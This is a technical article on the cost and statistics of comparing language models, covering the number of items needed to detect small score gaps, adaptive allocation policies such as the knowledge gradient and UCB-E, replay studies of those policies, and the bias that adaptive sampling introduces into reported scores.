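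ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that testing one model on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments, cost $26,000. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the models try to break into, and Constantin (2026) reports the costs of those tests in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

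| Comparison | Models | Items and runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, 2025 | 9 | 21,730 attempts on nine benchmarks, usually one per task for each agent | About $40,000 in total |
| Intelligence Index, October 2026 | Ten leading models | Nine evaluations, including sets of 1,000, 132, 70 and 40 tasks | $0.96 to $13.04 per task |
| ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | 1 | One semi-private test set | About $26,000 |
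| Zero Energy, December 2026 | 3 | One network, with 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 finished runs of GPT-6 Astra | Medians of $168 and $429 per run |

As recently as early 2025, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, Artificial Analysis tested 12 reasoning models for about $5,200 altogether.

None of these organisations was trying to select one model. Artificial Analysis publishes a score for every model, and a rule that tested weak models less would make those models' scores less precise. AISI wanted to know whether any model could break in. But a company choosing a model to deploy does face a selection problem and pays similar prices.

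### How many items a small gap needs

For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level, a gap δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times the standard error of the difference between the two averages. With σ and r as before, the number of items per model is therefore

n = 2σ²(1 − r) × 2.80² / δ²

With σ = 0.45 and r = 0.5, this gives the earlier figure of about 3,970 shared items for a two-point gap. If the two models answer different items, each needs about 7,950. A one-point gap takes four times as many items as a two-point gap, and a ten-point gap takes about 160 shared items.

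Many frontier test sets are far smaller than 3,970 items. For four sets from the Intelligence Index, the table shows the smallest gap between two models that a comparison could detect with 80% probability if each model attempted every task once, again with σ = 0.45 and r = 0.5. The scores are from the two best models in October.

| Test set | Tasks | Two best scores | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
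| HLE-Diamond, expert-level questions | 1,000 | 68% and 64% | 4 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0, coding | 132 | 46% and 42% | 11 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, research workflows | 70 | 63% and 59% | 15 points |
| CritPt v2 hard subset, physics | 40 | 72% and 69% | 20 points |

Only HLE-Diamond is large enough to detect the top model's lead over the second. Artificial Analysis runs each FrontierCode task three times, which would lower the smallest detectable gap from 11 points to about 7.5 if the noise splits between runs and questions as it did in Wang's measurements on MATH500.

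Averaging nine evaluations gives a more precise result, but two small sets make up a quarter of the index, with Terminal-Bench-Science at 15% and CritPt at 10%. With one run per task, these two sets alone would give the difference between two models' index scores a standard error of about 1.1 points. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists similarly close scores in November, with three models at 60, 59 and 57.

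These calculations treat the tasks as a sample from a larger set. If the evaluator cares only about the listed tasks, enough repeated runs will reveal any gap between the models.

Zero Energy is effectively a single item. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. At 95% confidence, these results are compatible with true success rates as low as 78% and 76%, so a difference of 20 points could go unnoticed. The models differ much more clearly in speed, with median times of 15.4 and 42.6 hours.

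### When the gaps are small beside the noise

Researchers in ranking and selection call this a low-confidence scenario, because the gaps between models are so small compared with the noise that the probability of correct selection stays well below 1 for the whole budget. In *Gradient-Based Myopic Allocation Policy*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2017) argue that the most popular allocation procedures do badly here because they ignore correlations between the comparisons.

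These correlations arise even if the models answer different items. To be selected, the best model has to beat every rival, and its own average enters every comparison. If that average is too low by chance, the model is likely to lose several comparisons at once. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the variances of three models' averages, with model 1 the best. The correlation between its two comparisons is

ρ = v₁ / √((v₁ + v₂)(v₁ + v₃))

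When the gaps are large, mistakes are rare and ρ hardly matters. But when the three true means are almost equal, the probability that model 1 has the highest average is approximately

1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

With equal variances, ρ is 0.5 and the probability is one third, the same as for a random guess. If the evaluator then quadruples model 1's samples, ρ falls to 0.2 and the probability to 28%. If she quadruples both rivals' samples instead, ρ rises to 0.8 and the probability to 40%. This explains why extra samples lowered the probability of correct selection in the earlier simulation of three nearly tied alternatives.

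Like the knowledge gradient, the gradient-based policy looks one step ahead, but it follows how quickly the probability of correct selection changes as each alternative receives more samples. It weighs the correlation against the means and variances that optimal computing budget allocation already uses. In numerical experiments, it worked well in the low-confidence scenario.

A contest organiser might want such a policy. A company has less reason to, because it loses little by choosing the worse of two nearly equal models. Whatever the true gap between two models, the expected opportunity cost is at most about 0.17 times the standard error of the difference. With 500 shared items, σ = 0.45 and r = 0.5, the standard error is 2.0 points, so the expected opportunity cost is at most about 0.34 points.

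Reducing that loss can be expensive. If the true gap is two points, going from 500 to 3,970 shared items lowers the expected loss from 0.32 points to less than 0.01. At the October prices of $10.04 per task for Claude Opus 5.5 and $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra, the extra answers would cost about $56,000.

### When models differ in price

The usual way to adapt the knowledge gradient to unequal prices is to divide each model's value by its price and test the model with the most value per dollar.

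Price can change which model the evaluator tests next. In the example with right-or-wrong scores, where she valued whole blocks of answers, an answer from B was worth about 0.00023 and one from A about 0.00006. Suppose B costs $10.04 per answer and A costs $1.27, the October price of GPT-6.1 Sol. An answer from A is then worth about twice as much per dollar as one from B, so she tests A next.

In a long evaluation, however, dividing by price has almost no effect on the one-step rule. If two models stay two points apart, σ is 0.45, and one costs 13 times as much as the other, the rule will have given the cheap model about 503 answers by the time the expensive one has 500. The value of another answer falls so steeply as a model's sample count grows that three extra answers offset the thirteenfold difference in price.

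If the two models answer different items, the variance of the comparison is lowest for a given budget when each model's number of answers is inversely proportional to the square root of its price. The cheap model should therefore get 3.6 times as many answers as the expensive one, which lowers the variance by 24% for the same money. Pairing, where both models answer the same items, is better still. At r = 0.5 it halves the variance, even with equal numbers of answers.

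Choosing answers by value per dollar can also waste the end of a budget. Suppose the evaluator has $10 left. A cheap model has one unanswered item, and answering it would cost $1 and be worth 0.02 points. An answer from an expensive model would cost $10 and be worth 0.10 points. The evaluator buys the cheap answer because it is worth twice as much per dollar, but then she can't afford the expensive one, so she gains 0.02 points instead of 0.10.

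Xie and colleagues subtract the price of testing instead of dividing by it. The evaluator chooses λ, which converts dollars into score units. If she would pay $1,000 for one more percentage point, λ is 0.01 per $1,000, and they subtract 0.001 for a $100 batch of answers. A configuration's Gittins index, the guaranteed score that would make her stop testing it, falls as the price of testing it rises.

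For a configuration with one batch left to run, the index α solves

s · f((m − α)/s) = λ × price

where m is the posterior mean, s is the standard deviation of the coming change in m, and f is the function from the knowledge gradient's formula. With m = 0.70 and s = 0.02, the index is 0.725 if the batch costs $100 and 0.696 if it costs $1,000. A rival with a guaranteed score of 0.71 would therefore make her stop testing the expensive configuration but not the cheap one. With more batches left, a computer works backwards from the last one. It can do this once in advance for each price, so choosing the next configuration takes only a table lookup.

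Xie and colleagues tested the policy on existing tables of scores, with a budget of 10% of the cost of a full evaluation. It usually reached a lower opportunity cost than UCB-E while spending less money. On the larger tables, its stopping rule could end the evaluation after about 1% of the full budget.

The proof that the policy is optimal doesn't cover a fixed budget, and the evaluator still has to choose λ. If λ is too small, the policy explores too much, and if it is too large, the policy stops too early. The evaluator also needs to know the prices in advance, which is hard for agents. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy cost about $50, less than a third of the median.

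### Waiting, setting up and changing models

Claude Fable 5.2 takes an average of 44.1 minutes per Intelligence Index task. At that speed, 4,000 answers would take four months one at a time. Ten batches of 400, each run in parallel, would take a little over seven hours if every task took the average time, but slow tasks would delay each batch.

Evaluators already run evaluations in parallel. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of virtual machines to cut evaluations from weeks to hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy would have taken about 185 hours in sequence at the median length. AISI tested the model over only four days, from 10 to 13 November, so AISI must have run several at once.

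With 100 idle machines, the one-step rule would assign the same model to all 100. A simple fix is to count answers in progress as part of n_x while leaving the posterior mean unchanged, then apply the rule again for the next machine. Che and Namkoong's method avoids the problem because it plans whole batches.

Each candidate also has a setup cost, which the evaluator pays before the model gives its first answer. Kapoor and colleagues dealt with incompatible interfaces, scaffolds written for particular models and failures that produced no error message. Suppose setting up a model costs $300 in engineering time and a full run costs $140, the median for GAIA. If the evaluator drops four of eight candidates after a quarter of the tasks, she saves $420 out of $3,520, or 12%. The formula for the next answer can't represent a setup cost, but she can add that cost to the price of a model's first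 block.

The models may also change during the evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without telling customers or changing the address they use. Services that resell access may run compressed versions of a model under the same name. Artificial Analysis now publishes an index of how much of a model's accuracy each provider preserves.

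Adaptive allocation makes such changes more harmful because it tests different models at different times. Suppose A and B run on the same service, which loses three points of accuracy partway through. If both models answer items at the same pace, their averages fall equally. But if A gave 80% of its answers before the change and B only 20%, A gains a false lead of 1.8 points. Testing all the remaining models in every batch prevents most of this error. Evaluators should also use fixed model versions where providers offer them.

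### Comparisons that suit the rule

A sequential rule helps by moving answers from models that can't win to those that can. Suppose an evaluator is comparing 100 prompts, ten of them serious contenders, with a budget of 10,000 answers. Equal allocation gives each prompt 100 answers. If 20 answers each are enough to rule out the other 90, each contender gets 820. With r = 0.5, the standard error of a comparison between two contenders falls from 4.5 points to 1.6.

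With three close rivals, even guessing perfectly which one to drop raises each remaining model's share of the budget only from a third to a half, which reduces the standard error by 18%. With two models, the rule keeps their sample counts equal, which is already optimal.

*On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou, Belardi and colleagues, 2024) measures the difficulty of a selection problem by adding up 1/gap² over all the rivals, where the gap is how far each one trails the best model. A rival two points behind adds 2,500, as much as 100 rivals each 20 points behind. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, the total for 154 models was 966. It rose to 4,462 without GPT-4 Turbo, which had a clear lead. Zhou and colleagues found that adaptive selection helped more when the top candidates were further apart.

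Whether a sequential rule is worth using depends as much on price as on difficulty. Zhou and colleagues estimated that a full evaluation of 153 models on AlpacaEval cost almost $800, less than a cent per answer. A rule that cut this by 90% would save about $720, which could easily be less than the cost of building and checking the adaptive system. On ARC-AGI-3, ending a clearly losing model's evaluation halfway could save about $13,000. Paid human ratings, as in Zouhar and colleagues' translation comparisons, can also be expensive enough to justify a sequential rule.

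On a small test set, the rule can save money without making the final choice clearer. Suppose eight agents compete on the leaderboard's 50 software tasks at the median price of $3.26 per task. Dropping six of them after 15 tasks saves about $680 of the $1,300 that full runs would cost. But the two remaining agents still have only 50 tasks each, which is enough to detect only gaps of about 18 points or more. The evaluator can spend the savings on repeated runs, but these remove only part of the noise.

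Scores can differ enough between settings of one model for the rule to be useful. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Intelligence Index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, for about ten times the cost per task. An evaluator who compares several models, each with several effort settings and prompts, has many candidates and probably many clear losers. She can use a sequential rule to narrow them down, then test the last two or three on the same new items.

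## What have experiments with adaptive evaluation found?

Most experiments with adaptive evaluation are replays. Researchers take a table of every model's score on every item, hide the scores, and reveal a few at a time according to an allocation policy. They then compare the policy's ranking or final choice with the result from the full table. The replay by Zouhar and colleagues comes closest to testing the idea behind the knowledge gradient, because one of its policies also looks one step ahead to choose which model to test next.

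### A one-step rule for rankings

Zouhar and colleagues want to rank the top models correctly, not just identify the best one. They give the model in rank k a weight of 1/k² and weight each pair of models by the product of the two models' weights. With 15 models, pairs that include the top model carry about 82% of the total weight.

Their one-step policy, confusion minimization, measures how certain the current order of each pair is. If models a and b have averages m_a and m_b, sample variances σ_a² and σ_b², and n_a and n_b answers, the certainty is

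P(a, b) = Φ(|m_a − m_b| / √(σ_a²/n_a + σ_b²/n_b))

Let P⁺(a, b) be the same quantity with n_a + 1 in place of n_a. The averages stay fixed, because the best guess is that the next score won't move them. The policy tests the model a with the largest value of

w_a × the sum over all other models b of w_b × [P⁺(a, b) − P(a, b)]

where w_a and w_b are the weights. Some of the paper's printed formulas contain slips in the variance terms, so anyone who implements the policy should use the form above.

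Like the knowledge gradient, confusion minimization calculates the benefit of one more score from each model and tests the model with the largest benefit. But the knowledge gradient counts only scores that would change the leader, so it depends on how far the next score could move a mean. Confusion minimization assumes the means stay the same and calculates how much more certain the current ranking would become. Both confusion minimization and the improved knowledge gradient add up comparisons between models, but the improved knowledge gradient includes only comparisons with the leader and allows the means to change.

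Holding the means fixed helps with right-or-wrong scores, because the calculated benefit of another answer doesn't drop to zero when a single answer can't change the leader. But if two means are exactly tied, the certainty is 50% however many answers the models have, so the calculated benefit of sampling them further is zero. The benefit is greatest for pairs whose gap is about as large as its standard error, whereas under the knowledge gradient, a sample's value is highest when the gap is zero.

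The two rules disagree about the earlier example with models A, B and C, where σ is 0.45.

| Model | Average | Answers | Knowledge gradient | Confusion minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| B | 0.70 | 50 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| C | 0.60 | 25 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

The knowledge gradient tests B. Confusion minimization tests C, because one more answer from C makes its third place noticeably more certain, while A and B are so close that a little extra precision hardly makes their order more certain. If the averages didn't change, confusion minimization would collect about 20 more answers from C before testing B.

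### Did the choice of adaptive rule matter?

Zouhar and colleagues replayed 37 human evaluation campaigns that the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ran from 2023 to 2025. Each campaign covered one language pair in one year, with about 15 models and 570 items on average. Together, the campaigns contain about 290,000 human scores. The researchers ran each simulation with 100 random seeds.

The measure of success was a weighted rank correlation between the policy's ranking and the ranking from all the scores. It equals 1 when every pair is in the right order, and each 0.02 below 1 means pairs carrying 1% of the weight are in the wrong order. The table also gives the ordinary rank correlation, which weights all pairs equally. Items came in random order.

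| Policy | Weighted correlation | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.922 | 0.880 |
| Equal allocation | 0.924 | 0.892 |
| Successive halving | 0.937 | 0.834 |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.943 | 0.898 |
| Successive Rejects | 0.949 | 0.878 |
| Confusion minimization | 0.950 | 0.881 |
| Rank-based sampling | 0.951 | 0.885 |
| Greedy oracle | 0.951 | 0.894 |

Rank-based sampling picks the next model at random, with probability inversely proportional to its current rank. With 15 models, the leader gets about 30% of the answers, the runner-up 15% and the last model 2%. The rule did as well as confusion minimization, even though it needs no prior, variance or lookahead.

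It also matched the greedy oracle, which has access to all the hidden scores and picks the model whose next score would most improve the weighted correlation. The oracle is not an upper limit, because it also optimizes only one step ahead. Zouhar and colleagues prove that finding the best set of scores to uncover is NP-hard even when the whole table is known, and note that a greedy choice can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

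In this replay, adaptive testing reduced the weighted share of model pairs in the wrong order from 3.8% under equal allocation to about 2.5% under the best policies. Those policies performed almost equally well, even though Successive Rejects eliminates models, rank-based sampling uses only the models' order, and confusion minimization calculates probabilities.

Other adaptive rules did no better than equal allocation, and some did worse. Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible mean for each model from its posterior and tests the model with the highest draw, was no improvement. Zouhar and colleagues also tried three versions of a policy that reduces uncertainty about scores or about unclear pairs, regardless of rank. These scored between 0.81 and 0.87, well below equal allocation. An adaptive rule has to concentrate on the leading models, because uncertainty about a weak model is rarely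 worth resolving.

There are two reasons not to conclude that all sensible rules are equally good. First, the correlations are averages over budgets of many sizes, and every policy gives nearly the same ranking when the budget is close to the full table, so averaging could hide larger differences at small budgets. Second, the choice of rule mattered more in the right-or-wrong version of the 50-model simulation, where rank-based sampling and confusion minimization both scored 0.979, Successive Rejects 0.961, the upper confidence bound policy 0.939 and equal allocation 0.938.

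The upper confidence bound policy probably did badly there because of its default setting. After 10,000 total answers, a model with 100 of them receives an uncertainty bonus of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a bonus that large, the policy spreads answers almost evenly across the models.

Improving the order of the items helped nearly as much as improving the allocation. When the researchers put the hardest items first, adjusted for annotation time, equal allocation rose from 0.924 to 0.942. Rank-based sampling rose to 0.962 with the additive model, which corrects for item difficulty. Without that correction, item order can make an adaptive policy do worse than equal allocation. With the easiest items first and raw averages, confusion minimization fell to 0.803 and the oracle to 0.649, while equal allocation scored 0.873.

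This replay did not include the knowledge gradient. The most similar policy tested did well, but so did a rule that uses only the current ranking.

### Live use

WMT has since used adaptive allocation with real annotators. The plan for its 2026 general translation task covers 23 language pairs (WMT, 2026). The organisers planned to have humans evaluate every system except obviously broken ones, rather than drop weak systems based on automatic scores. A related WMT announcement describes a sampling mechanism that "gradually samples weaker systems less and less".

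These announcements describe a procedure and give no results. A live run can't show by itself how much the procedure helped, since nobody collects the scores that equal allocation would have produced. To find out, the organisers would have to score a few language pairs in full and compare the two methods.

A live run can have problems that don't appear in a replay. Zouhar and colleagues warn that annotators may become stricter as weak translations disappear from their queue. A model scored mostly early would then have an unfair advantage over one scored mostly later.

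Wang and colleagues tested the knowledge gradient itself in their prompt search, querying GPT-3.5 directly instead of replaying stored scores. They used 13 tasks on which a default prompt template scored below 80%, such as finding rhymes or picking out words that start with a given letter. The model had to write an instruction for each task from a few examples of inputs and outputs, and the policy chose the features of the prompt that asked for this instruction.

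After 30, 20 or 10 measurements, each an average over the validation items, the researchers tested the highest-scoring instruction on up to 100 new items. The table shows test scores averaged over 13 tasks and 20 repetitions.

| Method | 30 measurements | 20 measurements | 10 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gradient | 0.628 | 0.617 | 0.580 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.595 | 0.593 | 0.570 |
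| EvoPrompt | 0.590 | 0.578 | 0.563 |
| Greedy | 0.575 | 0.576 | 0.549 |
| TRIPLE | 0.561 | 0.556 | 0.533 |

The knowledge gradient performed best at every budget, and with 20 measurements it did better than any other method did with 30. At both 20 and 30 measurements, its results also varied least between repetitions.

EvoPrompt rewrites prompts with an evolutionary algorithm, and TRIPLE eliminates candidates from a ready-made pool of 30. Both search through different prompts from the knowledge gradient, so their lower scores are weak evidence about the allocation policy. Thompson sampling and the greedy policy are fairer comparisons because they use the same prompts and statistical model as the knowledge gradient. With 30 measurements, the knowledge gradient leads Thompson sampling by 0.033, which is nearly five times the difference's standard error from run-to-run variation.

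The lead was larger on tasks where the choice of prompt made more difference. Across the 13 tasks, the relative improvement over Thompson sampling correlated at 0.89 with the spread of scores among randomly chosen prompts. On two easier tasks, the greedy policy did slightly better than the knowledge gradient.

This is good evidence for the knowledge gradient in a search of this kind, but it doesn't transfer directly to a comparison of eight models. Wang and colleagues had thousands of related prompts to search and only 30 measurements, so equal allocation was impossible, and they report no baseline that measures 30 random prompts. Each measurement also averaged many answers, so the policy avoided the problem that arises when a single answer can't change the leader.

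### How large the savings can be

The upper confidence bound policy UCB-E, which several later studies use as a competitor, produced much larger savings than those in the translation replay. Zhou and colleagues adapted it from bandit research to language models. It tests the model with the highest value of

average score + √(a/n)

where n is the number of answers the model has given and a controls how much the policy explores. The item is a random one that the model hasn't answered.

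With a = 1, the bonus for a model falls to the size of its gap after about 1/gap² answers. The policy therefore largely stops testing a model 30 points behind the leader after only about 11 answers. Zhou and colleagues' measure of difficulty, the sum of 1/gap² over all the rivals, is also a rough estimate of how many answers the policy needs. For AlpacaEval without GPT-4 Turbo, the sum is 4,462, or 3.6% of the table's 123,165 cells. For 205 prompts on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, it is 107,445, or 67% of the cells.

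Zhou and colleagues replayed six stored tables of scores 50 times each. On the AlpacaEval table without GPT-4 Turbo, their policies found a best model in every run with 8% of the scores, compared with 80% to 90% for the non-adaptive baselines. On the harder tables, the policies needed more than 20%. A model counted as best if its score was within a small tolerance of the top score or did not differ significantly from it in a statistical test.

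A second policy, UCB-E-LRF, predicts the missing scores with a low-rank factorization and tests each chosen model on the items with the most uncertain predictions. It needed about 10 percentage points less of the full budget than UCB-E on the hardest tables, but 2 to 3 points more on easy ones. The predictions help most when the leading candidates are close in performance.

The comparison somewhat favours the adaptive policies, because Zhou and colleagues set a = 1 after finding that it worked best on these same six tables, and an evaluator with new models couldn't choose a that way. All three competitors were non-adaptive, so the replay shows the benefit of adapting but not how UCB-E compares with the knowledge gradient or any other adaptive rule. The theoretical guarantee doesn't make up for these limitations, because its upper bound on the probability of an error can be far above 1. For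 the AlpacaEval table without GPT-4 Turbo, the bound is about 8 million even when the budget covers every cell.

By default, the policies gave the selected model 32 items at a time before choosing again. Smaller batches gave better results on hard tables, and batches of 128 were clearly worse. Small batches therefore keep most of the benefit of choosing after every answer. This matters for the knowledge gradient because a batch of 32 right-or-wrong answers can change the leader much more often than a single answer can.

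PULSE and the Gittins-index policy both outperformed UCB-E in most of the tests in their own papers. Synchronized Successive Rejects instead achieved large savings by eliminating models.

### When random sampling does as well

Adaptive evaluation saves less when there are few models to compare. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, ranked only four models at a time. They chose both which model to test and which item to test it on, using tasks such as summarisation and translation, with answers scored from 0 to 1.

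Their method comes from computerised testing in education. It gives every model an ability and every item a difficulty on a common scale, and predicts an average score of

1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

It estimates the difficulties beforehand from other models' scores. During the test, it looks at neighbouring models in the current ranking and finds the pairs whose order is still uncertain. Among the models in those pairs, it tests the one with the highest value of

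SE² / [(n + 1) × cost per item]

where SE is the standard error of the model's ability and n is its number of answers. It then gives that model the item whose difficulty is closest to its estimated ability.

This value is closely related to the knowledge gradient. For an ordinary average, SE² is σ²/n, so SE²/(n + 1) equals σ²/(n(n + 1)), the square of s_x in the knowledge gradient's formula. Both rules estimate how far one more answer is likely to move an estimate. The knowledge gradient then compares that movement with the gap to the leader, while Balkır and colleagues use the gap only to decide which pairs still need testing.

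Researchers collected full scores from 21 models on five datasets, then used them to simulate evaluations with a budget equal to the cost of 20 items per model. On average, the adaptive method's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the full ranking, compared with 0.62 for random sampling at the same cost. In a comparison of four models, which form six pairs, this means the adaptive method put about 0.75 pairs in the wrong order and random sampling about 1.1.

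Random sampling matched or beat the adaptive method on two of the nine combinations of dataset and scoring method. On GovReport, which tests summaries of government reports, it scored 0.820 to the adaptive method's 0.813. On Nemotron-PII, which tests whether a model can find personal information in text, it scored 0.717 to the adaptive method's 0.673.

Balkır and colleagues attribute the weak result on Nemotron-PII to items that distinguish poorly between models. That can't explain the result on GovReport, whose items distinguished best of all nine combinations, so 20 random items may already be enough to rank the models. The differences are also small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of at least 0.18 in each case.

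A fixed set of items was a stronger competitor to the adaptive method than random sampling. The researchers picked the items that had best separated earlier models and gave the same set to all four new ones. This had an average correlation of 0.71 and did best on four of the nine combinations. But when the new models came from developers whose models had not been used to choose the items, the fixed set tended to rank them in reverse order on both TruthfulQA measures, with correlations of −0.27 and −0.33. The adaptive method's correlations on those measures were 0.57 and 0.87.

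None of these results isolates the benefit of choosing which model to test, because the adaptive method differed from random sampling in how it chose models, chose items and estimated ability. The closest test of that benefit gave every model as many well-chosen items as the most-tested model had received. This raised the correlation only from 0.75 to 0.78, so adaptive allocation saved 32% of the items and 39% of the cost with a small loss of accuracy. The savings don't account for the cost of obtaining the initial scores from other models. An evaluator would have to compare about 70 models on a dataset before the savings covered that cost.

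### Choosing items or tasks instead of models

Sometimes running the models is cheap but getting correct answers is expensive, for example because a specialist has to write them. The evaluator can then run every model on every question, and only has to choose which questions to send to the specialist. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) introduces a policy for this case called SELECT-LLM.

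SELECT-LLM is also a one-step rule, but it measures the benefit of a step by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about which model is best. Let p_j be the current probability that model j is the best, and let s_jk be the similarity between the answers of models j and k to a question. The policy approximates the question with the greatest information gain by picking the one with the smallest value of

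the sum over all j and k of p_j × p_k × s_jk

This favours questions on which the likely winners disagree. Suppose models A and B each have a 45% chance of being the best and model C has 10%, and similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. The sum is 0.82 for a question on which A and B agree and C differs, and 0.505 for one on which A and C agree and B differs. The policy picks the second question because the correct answer might separate A from B. It then multiplies each model's probability by a factor that grows with the similarity between its answer and the correct one.

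Durmazkeser and colleagues replayed stored answers from 156 models on 23 datasets, with 1,000 random samples of questions from each. They counted how many correct answers each method needed to find the best model in every run. SELECT-LLM needed fewer than the strongest of five other methods on all 23 datasets. The reduction ranged from 15% on translation from Russian to 82% on XSum, a set of news summaries scored by their overlap with a reference summary.

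On the same XSum test, SELECT-LLM's mistakes were large. At the budget where it found the best model in 90% of runs, its 95th-percentile loss was 3.9% of the best score, compared with 2.0% for randomly chosen questions. An evaluator who cares about the size of the loss might therefore have preferred random questions there, although SELECT-LLM did better on this measure in most comparisons across all datasets.

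The SELECT-LLM result shows that one-step lookahead can work well in a replay when each step has a useful value. It is weaker evidence about how to allocate model answers, because SELECT-LLM assumes they are all already available. SELECT-LLM was also not compared with the knowledge gradient.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, let the policy choose both the task and two agents in each round. The policy then updates its ranking using the two agents' scores on that task. The error measure averages over all rounds, so it rewards finding a good ranking early, whereas an evaluator with a fixed budget cares only about the ranking after the last round.

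The experiments tested methods from rating systems, bandits, voting theory and game theory on simulated scores and on stored results from agents that play Atari games. Elo, the rating system from chess, was consistently reliable. Soft Condorcet Optimization, which looks for the ranking that conflicts least with the observed results, matched Elo on simulated scores and did significantly better on Atari.

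The batch version of Elo picks tasks and agents at random, so its accuracy comes from how it turns scores into a ranking. Elo uses only wins and losses, which probably helps with Atari, where one game may award a hundred points and another a hundred thousand. The choice of tasks mattered when different tasks favoured different agents. In that case, Lanctot and colleagues found that errors fell faster if the policy chose tasks that proportionally represented the range of rankings.

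### What the replays leave open

The studies differ in what they choose and in what they compare.

| Study | What the policy chooses | Source of scores | Methods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zouhar and colleagues | Model | Stored human scores, simulations | Equal allocation, elimination, bandit rules, confusion minimization |
| Wang and colleagues | Prompt | Live calls to GPT-3.5 | Knowledge gradient, Thompson sampling, greedy, two prompt optimisers |
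| Zhou and colleagues | Model, and in one version the item | Stored scores | Two adaptive policies, three non-adaptive baselines |
| Balkır and colleagues | Model and item | Stored scores | One adaptive method, random sampling, a fixed set of items |
| Durmazkeser and colleagues | Item | Stored answers | SELECT-LLM and five other ways to choose items |
| Lanctot and colleagues | Task and two agents | Simulations, stored Atari results | Elo, bandit rules, voting and game-theoretic methods |

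A replay treats each model's average score in the stored table as its true score. If two models are 0.1 points apart, the policy gets credit for choosing the higher one even if the gap is due to chance in the choice of questions or in a single run. Zhou and colleagues and Durmazkeser and colleagues reduce this problem by also reporting results that count a choice as correct if the model is close to the best.

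A stored table also contains a limited number of answers per model. In the translation replay, an average campaign had 570 scores for the leading model, and a policy that had used them all had to test another model. This cap makes adaptive policies look more alike at large budgets than they would with an unlimited supply of questions. Stored tables usually hold only one answer per question, so the replay doesn't show how a model's answers would vary if it were asked the same question again.

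These limits apply to every policy in a replay, so they may not change which one performs best. A bigger gap is that none of the four replays of language-model scores included the knowledge gradient. Researchers could test it without collecting new scores by running it on the same translation tables as rank-based sampling, once with single answers and once with small blocks. They could then report the opportunity cost at each budget as well as the ranking.

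## What can be reported after an adaptive evaluation?

An adaptive evaluation selects one model, and a company that only wants to deploy that model may need nothing more. Published evaluations usually also report a score for every model, a full ranking, or whether a model exceeds a limit on some dangerous ability. The answers an allocation policy collects can mislead readers about all three, because the number of answers behind each score depends on earlier scores.

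### Why the averages are biased

Suppose a model's true mean score is 0.70. The evaluator gives it ten items, drops it if it gets five or fewer right, and otherwise gives it 90 more. She drops it in 15% of runs. Its average score in those runs is 0.46, and she collects no more answers that could offset the bad luck. In the other 85%, the model averages 0.74 on the first ten items, which is lucky, but the next 90 bring its final average down to 0.704. Over all runs, the score she reports averages 0.668, more than three percentage points too low.

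Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that every model's expected average is at or below its true mean under any policy with two properties. First, if the policy selects a model, it would also have selected that model with a higher average from the same number of answers. Second, when the policy passes over a model, that model's scores don't affect which other model it selects. Greedy and upper confidence bound policies have both properties. Under such policies, a model's expected average equals its true mean only if the model's scores don't affect how many answers it gets.

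The downward bias can be larger for the better model. In an exact example from the same paper, two models answer one item each, and the third item goes to the one with the higher score, or to the first model if they tie. If the true means are p and q, the biases in the models' average scores are −½p(1 − p)q and −½q(1 − q)(1 − p). With p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, the first model's score is 4.8 points too low on average, and the second's is 2.4 points too low.

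The knowledge gradient doesn't satisfy this theorem's conditions. With two models and equal known variances, its allocation doesn't depend on the scores, so the averages are unbiased. With three or more models, a higher average for the leader widens its gap over every other model and can make the rule sample a model far behind instead. A lucky leader may therefore get fewer samples, and its average could be biased in either direction. A model that falls far behind after a poor start still gets few samples, so its low score tends to go uncorrected.

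Another problem with the winner's score is that it tends to be too high, even under equal allocation, because the evaluator picks the winner for having the highest score. If eight models all have a true mean of 0.70 and each answers a different set of 500 items, the highest score will be about 2.9 points too high on average. The evaluator can avoid this bias by testing the winner on new items and reporting only that result.

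The posterior means that the knowledge gradient uses remain valid after adaptive sampling if the prior and the noise model are right, because Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever policy collected the data. But they are accurate only on average over the models the prior describes. A reader who doubts the prior, or who wants a guarantee for one particular model, needs another method.

### Why ordinary intervals fail

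An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of answers in advance. Suppose a model's true mean is 0.70, and she tests it on a first round of 100 items and drops it if it scores below 65%. In the runs where she drops it, about 18% of the ordinary intervals miss the true mean, and all of those lie below it.

Checking the results repeatedly also causes errors. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models on 2,000 items and checked the ranking 200 times. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement about a rank in 30% of runs using one statistical test and 51% using another. With a single planned check, both rates were below 4%.

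### Weighting by known probabilities

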